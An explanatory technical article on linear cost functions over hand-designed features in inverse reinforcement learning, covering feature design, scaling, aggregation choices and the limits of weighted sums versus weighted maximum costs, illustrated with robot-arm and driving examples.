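# Linear cost functions over hand-designed features in inverse reinforcement learning

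## Inverse reinforcement learning and the linear cost function

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a numerical score for good and bad outcomes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. In the inverse problem, the algorithm is given the behaviour and has to infer the score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and researchers have since used inverse reinforcement learning to fly remote-controlled helicopters, predict the routes of taxi drivers and study animals. Much of this work assumes that the score is a weighted sum of a few measurable quantities that the agent might care about, such as the distance to an obstacle. A designer chooses these quantities in advance, so the algorithm only has to learn the weights.

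The usual reason for inferring a cost function from behaviour is that people can often perform a task well without being able to write down what makes a performance good. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could state the exact weights. Copying a driver's movements would avoid the question of what the driver wants, but the copy fails when the traffic differs, as it does on every drive, whereas an inferred cost function still applies when the other cars are in different positions.

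### From behaviour to cost

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm with seven joints that carries a cup of coffee across a workspace containing a laptop and a person. A *state* describes everything relevant at one moment, which here means the joint angles and the positions of the laptop and the person. The joint angles determine where the cup is and how far it tilts. An *action* is something the arm can do next, such as a small turn of the elbow. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with set probabilities. Running a policy from the start of a task to its end produces a *trajectory*, ξ, which is the sequence of states and, where they matter, the actions. In the simulation, each trajectory has 21 waypoints.

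Researchers usually combine the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another into a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Each trajectory also has a *cost*, a number that is lower for better trajectories. Most papers use reward instead, where higher is better. Cost is negative reward, so a trajectory with a reward of −3 has a cost of 3. All the formulas below use cost, including those originally written in terms of reward.

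In the forward problem, an algorithm is given the decision process and the cost, and looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost. In the inverse problem, the learner is given the process without the cost, plus some trajectories from a *demonstrator*, the person or agent whose preferences it tries to infer. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward function that "best explains" the observed behaviour. The definition leaves open what counts as the best explanation. Every method has to choose a criterion, because a cost of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good and so fits any demonstration.

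### The cup's journey as a weighted sum

A *feature* is a number that a fixed formula assigns to a state. Merker and colleagues use four that bear on the task: the cup's horizontal distance from the laptop, its height above the table, its horizontal distance from the person, and its uprightness, which runs from 1 for a vertical cup to −1 for an upside-down one. Adding up a state feature φ over all the waypoints gives a trajectory feature Φ. The cost of a trajectory is then

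C(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ_laptop Φ_laptop(ξ) + θ_table Φ_table(ξ) + θ_person Φ_person(ξ) + θ_upright Φ_upright(ξ)

where the *weight vector* θ is the list of four numbers that the learner is after:

- θ_laptop is the change in cost for each extra metre of distance from the laptop, and it is negative for a demonstrator who wants the cup to stay away from the laptop.
- θ_table is the change in cost for each extra metre of height, and it is positive for a demonstrator who wants the cup to stay low.
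- θ_person is the change in cost for each extra metre between the cup and the person, and it is negative for a demonstrator who worries about hot coffee near people.
- θ_upright is the change in cost for each extra unit of uprightness, and it is negative for a demonstrator who wants the coffee to stay in the cup.

An invented example shows how behaviour relates to the weights. It ignores the person and the tilt, and gives the arm two possible paths. The direct path keeps the cup on average 0.2 metres from the laptop and 0.1 metres above the table, which gives totals of 4.2 and 2.1 over 21 waypoints. The detour has averages of 0.4 and 0.3 metres, and totals of 8.4 and 6.3. Suppose θ_laptop is fixed at −1. If θ_table is 0.5, the direct path costs −4.2 + 1.05 = −3.15 and the detour costs −8.4 + 3.15 = −5.25, so the detour has the lower cost. (Costs can be negative because only the differences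 between paths matter.) If θ_table is 2, the direct path costs 0 and the detour costs 4.2, so the direct path has the lower cost. The two paths tie at θ_table = 1.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights from the demonstrator's choices. An observer who sees the demonstrator take the detour, and assumes that the demonstrator picked the lower-cost path, concludes that θ_table is at most 1 when θ_laptop is −1. This choice gives one inequality on the weights. Choices between paths that differ in other ways add more inequalities and shrink the set of weight vectors that satisfy all of them.

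### Why linearity simplifies the problem

A policy seldom produces the same trajectory every time, so comparing policies means comparing expected costs. Let the cost of a single state be c(s) = θ·φ(s), and let γ be a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. (For a task of fixed length, such as the cup's journey, γ can be 1, which gives back the plain sum.) Abbeel and Ng derive the expected value of a policy π in a few lines, which read as follows with cost in place of reward:

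expected cost of π = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ) ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ) ]

= θ · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

= θ · μ(π)

The second line replaces the cost of each state with its weighted sum of features. The third line moves θ outside the expectation, because θ is the same at every step of every trajectory and expectation is linear. The brackets then contain the average total of each feature under the policy. These averages are the policy's *feature expectations*, written μ(π) in the last line.

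The linear form separates expected cost into two factors: the weights, which depend on what the demonstrator wants, and the feature expectations, which depend on how the arm moves. A learner can estimate the feature expectations from demonstrations without knowing the weights, by summing each feature along each recorded trajectory and averaging over the trajectories. Ten demonstrations of 21 waypoints each, with the angle and position of every joint at each waypoint, contain several thousand numbers, but four averages, one per feature, are enough to compute expected cost for any given weights. Two policies with equal feature expectations have equal expected cost under every possible θ, including the demonstrator's own. A neural network that maps states directly to costs generally doesn't allow the demonstrations to be summarised this way, because a change in its parameters can alter the cost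 of each state differently, so the learner has to go back to the individual states.

The four averages also lose information. A cup that stays 0.3 metres from the laptop has the same average distance as one that spends half its journey at 0.05 metres and half at 0.55. If distance is the only laptop feature, both journeys get the same laptop cost under every weighting, even though most laptop owners would prefer one to the other. Counting the waypoints within 0.1 metres of the laptop instead would distinguish them. The choice of features therefore determines which differences between trajectories can affect the cost, before the learner sees any data.

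### Where the form came from

The field adopted the weighted sum to make computation possible. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins with problems that have a finite number of states, where the unknown reward can be a table with one entry per state. The observed policy is optimal only if its action in each state is at least as good as every alternative, and each such comparison is a linear inequality in the table's entries. Linear programming can then search for a table that satisfies all the inequalities.

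That approach breaks down when the states are continuous. Dividing the range of each of an arm's seven joints into a hundred steps already gives 10¹⁴ states, and with truly continuous angles nobody can write down the table, or the full list of inequalities either. Ng and Russell therefore restricted the unknown to a combination of fixed *basis functions*:

c(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θ_dφ_d(s)

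The functions φ are known, and only the d weights are unknown. The inequalities stay linear because a policy's expected cost is the same weighted sum of its expected costs under each basis function alone. Parr's (2024) lecture slides from Brown University, *Learning From Observing Behavior*, list the accompanying compromises: the learner checks only a sample of the inequalities, penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, and bounds the weights.

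Four years later Abbeel and Ng turned the same formula from an approximation used by the learner into a claim about the expert. They assumed that the expert has a "true" reward function, that it is a linear combination of known features, and that the expert is trying to optimise it "without necessarily succeeding". In their first experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 cells. A table of rewards would have needed 16,384 entries, but they divided the grid into 64 square blocks and used one feature per block, so the learner had only 64 weights to find. They also defined the true reward using the same blocks, which guaranteed that it was linear in the features. If one cell had been valuable and its neighbour in the same block worthless, no setting of the weights could have expressed the difference. The cost functions that a learner can represent make up its *hypothesis space*,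 which for a linear cost contains only the weighted sums of the given features.

"Linear" describes only how the features combine. The features themselves can be nonlinear. The distance from cup to laptop is a nonlinear function of seven joint angles, and a designer can put thresholds, squares or products inside a feature. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) reports that this was part of the original case for the linear form, with Ng and Russell holding that linear rewards are generally sufficient because the basis functions can absorb the nonlinearity. That is true if the set of basis functions is rich enough, but much less obviously so for four features that a roboticist chose by hand.

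In 2026 Merker and colleagues still use a linear reward over trajectory features, citing Abbeel and Ng's paper among their precedents, and they allow the features to come from a designer, from training or from a language model. Shi and Knox also use a linear reward, partly because people can read the weights and partly because their method relies on its geometry. They ask which of two trajectories someone prefers, and each answer defines a plane through the space of weight vectors and rules out everything on one side, much as the choice of the detour did above. These are good reasons for an engineer to want a linear cost, but they aren't evidence that people's preferences are linear in the features.

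### What the form assumes

Suppose a demonstrator carries the cup within five centimetres of the laptop. A learner with the four features above will probably infer that the laptop matters little, and that may be right. But the demonstrator may instead have been avoiding a vase that no feature measures, may consider any gap above three centimetres as good as any other, or may have meant to keep well clear and misjudged the distance. All four explanations fit the trajectory, and each of the last three breaks a different assumption.

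In the vase example, the assumption that the right features are present fails. Abbeel and Ng allow for a true reward that differs from every weighted sum of the features by some error at each state. Their algorithm may then do worse than the expert, by an amount that grows at most in proportion to the largest error. This guarantee is reassuring when the features nearly capture what the demonstrator cares about. If the designer has left out something that matters a great deal, the largest error is large and the guarantee permits a large loss.

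The three-centimetre gap conflicts with the assumption that preferences add up. In a weighted sum, an extra metre from the laptop has the same value whether the cup is nearly touching the keyboard or already across the room, and the tradeoff between distance and height is the same however far the cup is tilted. A person may reasonably mind a tilted cup only when it is over the laptop, but no weighting of separate distance and tilt features can represent that preference. The designer would have to add a feature that combines the two.

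Inferring a reward from behaviour always requires an assumption about how the two are related, as the research news site AIhub explained in *Understanding the Impact of Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The strictest assumption is that the demonstrator acts optimally. A common looser one is that the demonstrator errs at random, and that errors are rarer the more reward they lose. Neither fits someone who guides a heavy robot arm by hand and leaves the cup tilted on every run because the wrist joint is stiff. From those demonstrations, a learner will infer a small weight on keeping the cup upright, even if the person strongly dislikes spilling coffee.

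## Choosing features and writing them as formulas

Before a learner can fit weights, a designer has to choose the features and write a formula for each one. For a robot arm in a home, designers usually choose distances to obstacles, people and the table, the efficiency of the path, and how upright the arm keeps the object it is carrying. For driving, they choose speed, heading, position in the lane and distance to other cars. For predicting a taxi driver's route, they choose the type of road. Average position can also be a feature, but it is a risky choice. Two designers can choose the same features and still write formulas that rank two paths in opposite orders.

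### From concerns to measurements

Shi and Knox describe a procedure for people who have never designed a reward. The designer lists the objectives of a task and asks why each one matters, which usually leads to a shorter list of more basic objectives. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time, so one variable, trip duration in seconds, replaces them. "Drive safely" leads to avoiding collisions, for which Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as a measurable stand-in. This is imperfect because a driver who brakes hard to avoid a collision also produces a high peak. When an algorithm could exploit a stand-in, they recommend using several, chosen so that the only way to score well on all of them is to do roughly what the designer wanted.

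The list of variables is often too long, so Shi and Knox prune it with a graph of causes and effects. A designer can drop a variable after accounting for all of its direct causes, and an algorithm finds the least burdensome set that accounts for everything of interest. In the cup task, tilt and acceleration largely determine whether coffee spills, so a designer who measures both might leave out the spill. But a linear cost would then miss that coffee spills only once the tilt passes some angle, because a weighted sum of tilt and acceleration has no such threshold.

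Other designers ask experts. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses 30 features developed in consultation with engineers experienced in aerospace simulation and control. The features were meant to serve three tasks without being tailored to any of them. The simulated evaluators in the experiments used only some of the 30, so the learner also had to identify those features. A broad list is less likely to omit something important, but it leaves more weights to determine.

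### Reasons for hand design

Hand-written features are attractive mainly because they let a learner manage with less data. Suppose a person demonstrates once how to carry the cup around the laptop. A learner that works from raw joint angles and positions could conclude that the person wants the cup away from the laptop. But Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that it could also conclude that the person likes curved paths, or cares only about keeping the cup upright. In the simulation by Merker and colleagues, each waypoint contains 109 numbers. With only four weights to learn, the data has far fewer explanations to rule out.

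People can also read and set the weights themselves. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan gave participants four sliders, one for each weight in a robot arm's reward. The features measured how close the gripper was to a person's torso, the person's head and a vase, and how far it was from a table. Participants adjusted the sliders until the arm's path resembled a target path on the screen. Sliders would be of little use for a neural network with thousands of parameters.

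Planning is also faster. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) compares demonstrations with a sample of 1,500 possible trajectories. Once a computer has a trajectory's three feature totals, it can calculate the trajectory's cost under new weights with three multiplications and two additions. Speed matters most when a person pushes the arm during a task, because the arm has to replan while the person is still holding it.

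The cost still applies when the laptop moves, because the laptop's position is an input to the distance feature. The same is true of the other cars in Abbeel and Ng's driving example.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, however, describe feature design as slow trial and error that even experts find hard. They also note that replacing the weighted sum with a neural network doesn't remove the limits set by the features. A network that receives only the four cup features can't respond to the vase, which none of them measures.

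### What each formula treats as equal

In one of their examples, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues have an arm move cups from a shelf to a kitchen table with a laptop on it. They use three features:

Φ_efficiency(ξ) = Σₜ (‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ / Δt)²

Φ_table(ξ) = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x_table‖

Φ_laptop(ξ) = Σₜ max{0, L − ‖xₜ − x_laptop‖}

Here xₜ is the position at step t, Δt is the time between steps, the double bars denote straight-line distance, and L is the radius of a sphere around the laptop. All three features measure something to keep low, so their weights in the cost are zero or positive. (The laptop weight in the earlier example was negative because that feature measured distance from the laptop, whereas this one measures intrusion into its surroundings.)

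The efficiency feature adds up squared speeds. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues fix the total time, so the arm has to move faster along a longer path. If Δt is 1, a path of length D in n equal steps scores n(D/n)² = D²/n, so doubling the length quadruples the score. Uneven movement also raises the score. Moving one metre in four steps of 0.25 m scores 0.25, while steps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 m score 0.52. If the number of steps could vary, the formula would favour slower movement, since D²/n shrinks as n grows.

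With the table feature, each extra centimetre of distance adds the same amount to the cost, however far away the cup already is. If x_table is a single point on the table, moving the cup sideways from that point also raises the cost, even at the same height.

The laptop feature ignores everything outside the sphere. With L = 0.3 m, the penalty is 0.2 at a distance of 0.1 m, and zero at 0.3 m, 1 m or 5 m. Many people would agree that 1 m is as good as 5 m. The formula also implies that two steps at 0.2 m are exactly as bad as one step at 0.1 m, which they might not accept. The learner can scale the penalty by changing its weight, but it can't move the boundary. If the demonstrator feels uneasy whenever the cup comes within half a metre, no weight produces a penalty at 0.4 m.

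Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, replace the sharp boundary with a gradual one:

Φ_table(ξ) = Σₜ (1 − exp(−|zₜ − z_table|))

Φ_human(ξ) = Σₜ (1 − exp(−dₜ²))

The table feature uses only the height z, which treats the table as an infinite plane and removes the problem with sideways movement. The distance d runs from the gripper to a line through the person's body or arm, so when the line runs through the body, a cup at ankle height counts the same as one at face height. Ratner's separate features for the head and torso can have different weights. Jeon and colleagues' efficiency feature adds up squared changes in joint angles, so turning the wrist by ten degrees adds as much to the feature as turning the shoulder by ten degrees, even though the shoulder moves the whole arm.

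The exponential makes the feature more sensitive to changes at short distances. If distances are in metres, rising from 0.1 to 0.2 m above the table changes the feature by 0.086, while rising from 2.0 to 2.1 m changes it by 0.013. The units inside the exponential therefore affect behaviour. With distances in centimetres, the feature reaches 0.99 at a height of 5 cm and barely changes above that. Adjusting the weight can't fix this, because the weight multiplies the feature after the exponential has flattened it.

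Both of these features grow with distance. Jeon and colleagues minimise the weighted sum with no negative weights, so the formula as printed draws the arm towards both the table and the person. Someone might want the arm near the table, but Jeon and colleagues aim to keep it away from people. Using exp(−d²) alone would penalise closeness.

Features may need to capture direction as well as distance. *Co-active Learning to Adapt Humanoid Movement for Manipulation* (2016) observes that people expect a robot to carry a full cup of water around a laptop, not above it. A sphere of radius 0.3 m allows the cup to pass 0.35 m above the keyboard at no cost. Merker and colleagues' horizontal distance penalises that path, but the penalty is the same at 5 cm above the keyboard as at 1 m. The humanoid paper instead scores the direction in which the arm swerves near each obstacle, and the score decays exponentially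 as the arm moves away. The weights can then favour going around an object over going above it.

Merker and colleagues' uprightness feature can give the same total to a slight, sustained tilt and a large, brief one. The feature equals the cosine of the tilt angle, which hardly changes near vertical: a tilt of 10 degrees lowers it from 1 to 0.985. Holding the cup at 10 degrees for all 21 waypoints therefore lowers the total by about 0.32. Holding it upright except for one waypoint at 47 degrees lowers the total by the same amount, even though this would spill a half-full cup and the steady 10-degree tilt probably wouldn't.

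Sometimes people want a middle value rather than the highest or lowest possible. Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, score a simulated car's speed v with −(v − 1)², which is highest at v = 1. The weight sets how much departures from that speed matter, but the designer chooses the preferred speed. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) includes both speed and speed × (1 − speed) among its features for a robot that puts a banana on a shelf. The extra weight lets the demonstrations determine which speed is best. With a cost of −a·v − b·v(1 − v) and b positive, the best speed is ½ + a/(2b), so a = 0 puts it at 0.5, while a = 0.4 and b = 1 put it at 0.7.

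Katz and colleagues design their features so that higher values are better, but their printed lane feature is exp[min((x − 0.17)², x², (x + 0.17)²)], where −0.17, 0 and 0.17 are the lane centres. This value grows as the car drifts from the centre of its lane, so the formula is probably missing a minus sign. If the weights could take either sign, the learner would correct the error by making this weight negative. Katz and colleagues allow only non-negative weights, so a positive weight on the printed feature would reward driving between lanes.

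### Sum, average or closest approach

A formula for a single state does not specify how to combine the states of a trajectory. Suppose path P stays 0.5 m from the laptop for four steps, and path Q is 0.1 m away for one step and 0.9 m away for the other three. The two paths compare as follows under five plausible laptop features.

| Laptop feature | Path P | Path Q | Safer path |
|---|---|---|---|
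| Average distance (m) | 0.5 | 0.7 | Q |
| Minimum distance (m) | 0.5 | 0.1 | P |
| Total penalty inside 0.3 m | 0 | 0.2 | P |
| Total of exp(−d), d in metres | 2.43 | 2.12 | Q |
| Total of exp(−d/0.1), d in metres | 0.03 | 0.37 | P |

With average distance, three comfortable steps can make up for one near miss. The last two rows use the same kind of formula but give different results, because the first of them fades over about a metre and the second over about ten centimetres.

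The choice of feature also changes what a learner infers. Suppose the paths differ only in their distance from the laptop, and the demonstrator chooses P because Q nearly touches it. If the only laptop feature is average distance, the choice implies 0.5θ ≤ 0.7θ, so θ is zero or positive, and the learner wrongly concludes that the demonstrator is indifferent to the laptop or wants the cup near it. With minimum distance, the same choice implies 0.5θ ≤ 0.1θ, so θ is zero or negative, which fits a person who wants to keep the cup away.

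Minimum distance also loses information, since it is the same whether a trajectory spends one step or its whole length at 0.1 m. It is also awkward for planners that add up costs step by step, because they have to keep track of the closest approach so far. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain et al., 2016) divides each trajectory into three equal parts and records the minimum distances within each part, including the distances to the table and to the nearest surface below. A close pass at the start then counts separately from one at the end. The paper also uses the highest and lowest positions of the wrist and elbow, which a feature based only on the gripper would miss.

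Positive and negative values of a feature can cancel when averaged. Let x be the cup's sideways position in metres. One path runs straight along x = 0, and another swings through −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Both have an average position of 0, so this feature adds the same amount to their costs whatever its weight, and a demonstrator's choice between them gives no information about that weight. The average of x² separates them, since it is 0 for the straight path and 0.5 for the swinging one. However, x² does not distinguish left from right, which may matter if the laptop is always on the left.

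The choice between summing and averaging matters when trajectories differ in length. Suppose one path has five steps that cost 1 each and another has twenty steps that cost 0.3 each. The short path has the lower total (5 versus 6), but the long path has the lower average (0.3 versus 1). A sum suits harms that build up with exposure, such as the risk of carrying hot coffee past a person, because an average ignores how long the exposure lasts.

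The sum also depends on where the designer puts zero on the cost scale. Subtracting 1 from the cost of every step changes the totals to 0 and −14, so the long path now has the lower total, though the difference between a good step and a bad one hasn't changed. The averages fall to 0 and −0.7 and keep their order. Giving every trajectory the same number of steps avoids the problem, because the sum is then a fixed multiple of the average, and adding a constant to the step cost shifts every total equally. Merker and colleagues do this with their 21 waypoints.

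### Units and scale

Changing the units of a feature should make no difference to a linear cost. If the laptop distance goes from metres to centimetres, its values become 100 times larger, and a weight 100 times smaller gives the same cost for every trajectory. In general,

θφ = (θ/k)(kφ)

for any positive k. A raw weight therefore says nothing about importance until the reader knows the units. A weight of −0.01 per centimetre and a weight of −1 per metre express the same preference.

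Most methods, however, also restrict the weights. Many use a *prior*, a set of probabilities that the learner assigns to the weights before seeing any data. A common prior treats large weights as unlikely, which makes the choice of units matter. Suppose the demonstrated path is one metre better than an alternative in both total distance from the laptop and total height above the table. The learner looks for the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that make the demonstrated path's cost one unit lower. With both features in metres, the weights are both 0.5 in size, and each feature accounts for half of the cost difference. With the laptop distance in centimetres, the two advantages become 100 and 1, the smallest weights are 100/10,001 and 1/10,001, and the laptop accounts for 99.99% of the difference. From the same demonstration, the learner now infers that the person cares almost entirely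 about the laptop instead of equally about both features.

A limit on the weights can have the same effect. When learning from demonstrations, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues consider 19 weight vectors, built by giving each of three features a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1 and then scaling each vector to length 1. No nonzero weight in a vector is more than twice another. If paths typically differed a hundred times more in the table feature than in the laptop feature, the table feature would outweigh the laptop feature under every vector that gave it any weight. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a linear reward to the behaviour of payment fraudsters, discourages large weights and clips each weight to the same range. A behavioural feature that varies by only 0.01 can then change the reward by at most a hundredth of the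 maximum weight, however much it matters to the fraudster.

Scale can distort learning even without a prior or a limit. In *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning*, Winqvist, Lourenço and colleagues (2023) give an example with a cup and a laptop in which an expert corrects the feature totals of past trajectories. Each weight moves by 0.001 times the change in its feature's total. One correction raises a total from 5 to 50, which moves the weight by 0.045. If the same feature were in units a hundred times smaller, the weight would move by 4.5. The feature's values would also be a hundred times larger, so the correction would change a trajectory's cost 10,000 times as much.

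The usual remedy is to normalise the features. Katz and colleagues scale their driving features so that none exceeds 1 in size when averaged over a trajectory, and Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues normalise theirs so that the weights show relative importance. This makes the weights easier to compare, but the result depends on which trajectories set the scale. If the laptop distance ranges only from 0.9 to 1.1 m in the designer's sample, dividing by that range makes a shift of 20 cm count as much as the full range of cup tilts. A designer who normalises the features and uses a prior that treats all weights alike also assumes that each feature's full range is about equally likely to matter. This is often a reasonable starting point, but there may be too few demonstrations to correct the assumption if it is wrong.

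### A short checklist

- For each feature, write down two situations that the formula scores as equal, and ask the people who will use the robot whether they agree.
- Calculate the feature for one clearly good state and one clearly bad one, to check its sign.
- Test the choice of sum, average or extreme value on a brief near miss, and on two trajectories of different lengths.
- Express distances relative to objects, so that the feature still works when the objects move.
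- Decide which thresholds, preferred values and length scales to fix in the formula, since the weights can't change them later.
- Normalise before setting a prior or a limit on the weights, and record which trajectories set the scale.
- Refit the weights with one feature in different units. If the robot's behaviour changes, the units are influencing the result.

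## Preferences that no weighted sum can express

A demonstrator can have a sensible preference that no weights reproduce, even when the designer has included every relevant feature. Suppose the arm can carry the cup along three paths, and the demonstrator cares about two costs: how far the cup intrudes on the space around the laptop and on the space around a person. Path A costs (0, 10), keeping clear of the laptop but passing very close to the person. Path B costs (10, 0) and does the reverse. Path C runs between them and costs (6, 6). The demonstrator chooses C because it does not pass very close to the laptop or the person.

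Let the weights be w for the laptop and 1 − w for the person, with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1. Then C costs 6 for every value of w, while A costs 10(1 − w) and B costs 10w. The costs of A and B add up to 10, so the lower of the two is at most 5, and C is never the lowest-cost path. If a learner assumes that the demonstrator took the lowest-cost path, the comparison with B requires w ≥ 0.6 and the comparison with A requires w ≤ 0.4, which cannot both hold.

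The learner's best fit is w = 0.5, where C comes closest to having the lowest cost. A robot that plans with this weight takes A or B, the paths the demonstrator avoided. Allowing negative weights makes the problem worse. With both weights at −1, A and B cost −10 and C costs −12, so the learner can explain the choice perfectly by inferring that the demonstrator wants the cup close to both the laptop and the person.

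### The Pareto front

*Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) traces this failure to the shape of the available trade-offs. One path *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every cost and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of paths that no other path dominates, and it includes A, B and C. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. With two costs, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

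Each path can be plotted as a point on a graph with one cost on each axis. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. As the line slides towards lower costs, the last point it touches is the cheapest path. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) uses this geometry to show that a weighted sum reaches only the part of the front that lies on the boundary of the convex hull. The segment from A to B passes through (5, 5), and C lies on the higher-cost side of it. If C had cost (4, 4), equal weights would have selected it.

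A designer who tries a hundred weights still sees only two paths, because every w below 0.5 selects B and every w above 0.5 selects A. Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, likewise warn that very different weights can give similar or identical solutions.

A policy that tosses a coin between A and B has expected costs of (5, 5), both lower than C's. Anyone who judges policies by their expected feature totals, as the linear form assumes, should therefore prefer the coin toss to C. The demonstrator who wants to avoid close passes wouldn't, because every toss leads to one.

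Dents are common when a robot can go around obstacles in different ways. A path halfway between one that passes to the left of a laptop and one that passes to its right goes straight over the laptop, so a blend of two good paths can be a bad one. In the simplest example from Wilde and colleagues, a robot has to get past two obstacles while keeping its path short and its distance from the obstacles large. The weighted sum finds only a few of the Pareto-optimal paths, and no choice of weights fills the large gaps between them.

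### Using the largest cost instead of the total

Wilde and colleagues replace the sum with a maximum:

C_max(ξ) = max{θ₁Φ₁(ξ), θ₂Φ₂(ξ), …, θ_dΦ_d(ξ)}

With both weights at 0.5, A and B cost 5 and C costs 3, so C wins. The number of weights is the same as before, but now some choice of weights selects each path on the front. To select a path whose costs are all positive, set each weight to 1 divided by the path's own cost on that feature. Every weighted cost is then 1, and any path with a lower maximum would have to be better on every feature, which would mean that it dominated the first. (Wilde and colleagues also add a tiny multiple of the plain sum to break ties, since otherwise (6, 6) and (6, 1) would score the same.)

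They compared the two formulas in simulation by drawing 200 random weight vectors for each formula and planning a path with each vector. The largest gap in the table is the greatest distance from any point on the front to its nearest planned path, after scaling the costs to a common range.

| Planning problem | Distinct paths: sum | Distinct paths: maximum | Largest gap: sum | Largest gap: maximum |
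|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles | 9 | 17 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Driving on three lanes, four costs | 22 | 29 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Network of 1,000 points, total closeness to obstacles | 11 | 40 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Network of 1,000 points, closest approach to obstacles | 6 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The number of paths can exaggerate the benefit of the maximum. In the third problem the maximum finds almost four times as many paths as the sum, but the largest gap shrinks by only about a quarter, so many of the extra paths resemble ones the sum found. The simulations involved no people, so they show which trade-offs a cost function can express, but not how often anyone wants the ones that a weighted sum misses. Wilde and colleagues left it to future work to learn a person's preferences with the maximum.

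Taking the maximum also requires an odd assumption, that only the worst weighted cost matters. With equal weights, it ranks (5.9, 5.9) above (6, 0). Many people would accept an extra 0.1 of intrusion on the laptop to keep the cup entirely clear of the person, and a weighted sum can express that preference.

Planning is also harder with a maximum. Under a weighted sum, a planner searching a network of points can keep only the lowest-cost route to each point, because whatever comes next adds the same amount to every route. Under a maximum, the rest of the journey can change which route is better. Suppose two routes reach the same point with costs of (2, 4) and (4, 2), and the weights are equal. If the rest of the journey adds (0, 4), the second route is better, but if it adds (4, 0), the first is. The planner has to keep both, and the number of routes to keep can grow exponentially. Wilde and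 colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. On networks of 2,000 points, their nearly optimal search took about 250 times as long as an ordinary shortest-path search, or 35 times as long when guided by an estimate of the remaining cost. Both versions still finished within three seconds on average.

Kalavadia and colleagues speed up planning by repeatedly cutting a segment out of a path and replanning it with a weighted sum under new weights. This works because the Pareto front for a short segment is often convex even when the front for the whole path is not. A path that no single weight vector selects can therefore consist of segments that are each optimal under their own weights. With two costs and 2,000 random weightings, the weighted sum found 15 distinct Pareto-optimal paths, the exact maximum found 69, and the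 faster search found 52.

Their last experiment closely resembles the cup task. A simulated arm with seven joints moves from a kitchen counter to the sink, and the costs are path length, closeness to the stove and height of the hand. Exact planning with the maximum took 1,048.4 seconds on average. The faster search took 2.7 seconds, and its paths cost about 1% more than the best possible. The faster search is quick enough to plan a task in advance, but probably too slow for a robot that has to replan while someone is pushing its arm.

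It is also hard to tell which weights will produce a given trade-off, as Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*. Their planner avoids weights and searches for the whole Pareto front at once. In a workspace with three kinds of route, planning with a weighted sum for 30 seconds at each of 101 weightings produced only two clusters of paths. A single 30-second run of the new planner found paths of all three kinds. In a more cluttered workspace, one run found 124 Pareto-optimal paths. A person could pick one of these paths directly, but that choice wouldn't give the robot a cost function for its next task.

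### Strict priorities and refusals to choose

A demonstrator might want the least possible risk of a spill, and care about path length only when two paths carry exactly the same risk. Razzaq and colleagues prove that giving each path a single numerical score cannot reproduce this ordering when both costs vary continuously. Each level of risk would need its own interval of scores, to leave room for ranking path lengths within it. These intervals couldn't overlap, and there are more levels of risk than there can be non-overlapping intervals on the number line. Rounding the features can make the preference expressible. If both costs are whole numbers from 0 to 99, a weight of 100 on risk and 1 on length gives exactly the right order.

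Finding a weight that approximates a strict priority can be awkward. Razzaq and colleagues simulated a robot that should maximise its clearance from obstacles first and shorten its path second. With a weight of 0.01 on length and 1 on clearance, path lengths varied widely from run to run. Raising the weight on length to 0.05 biased the planner towards a shorter corridor with less clearance.

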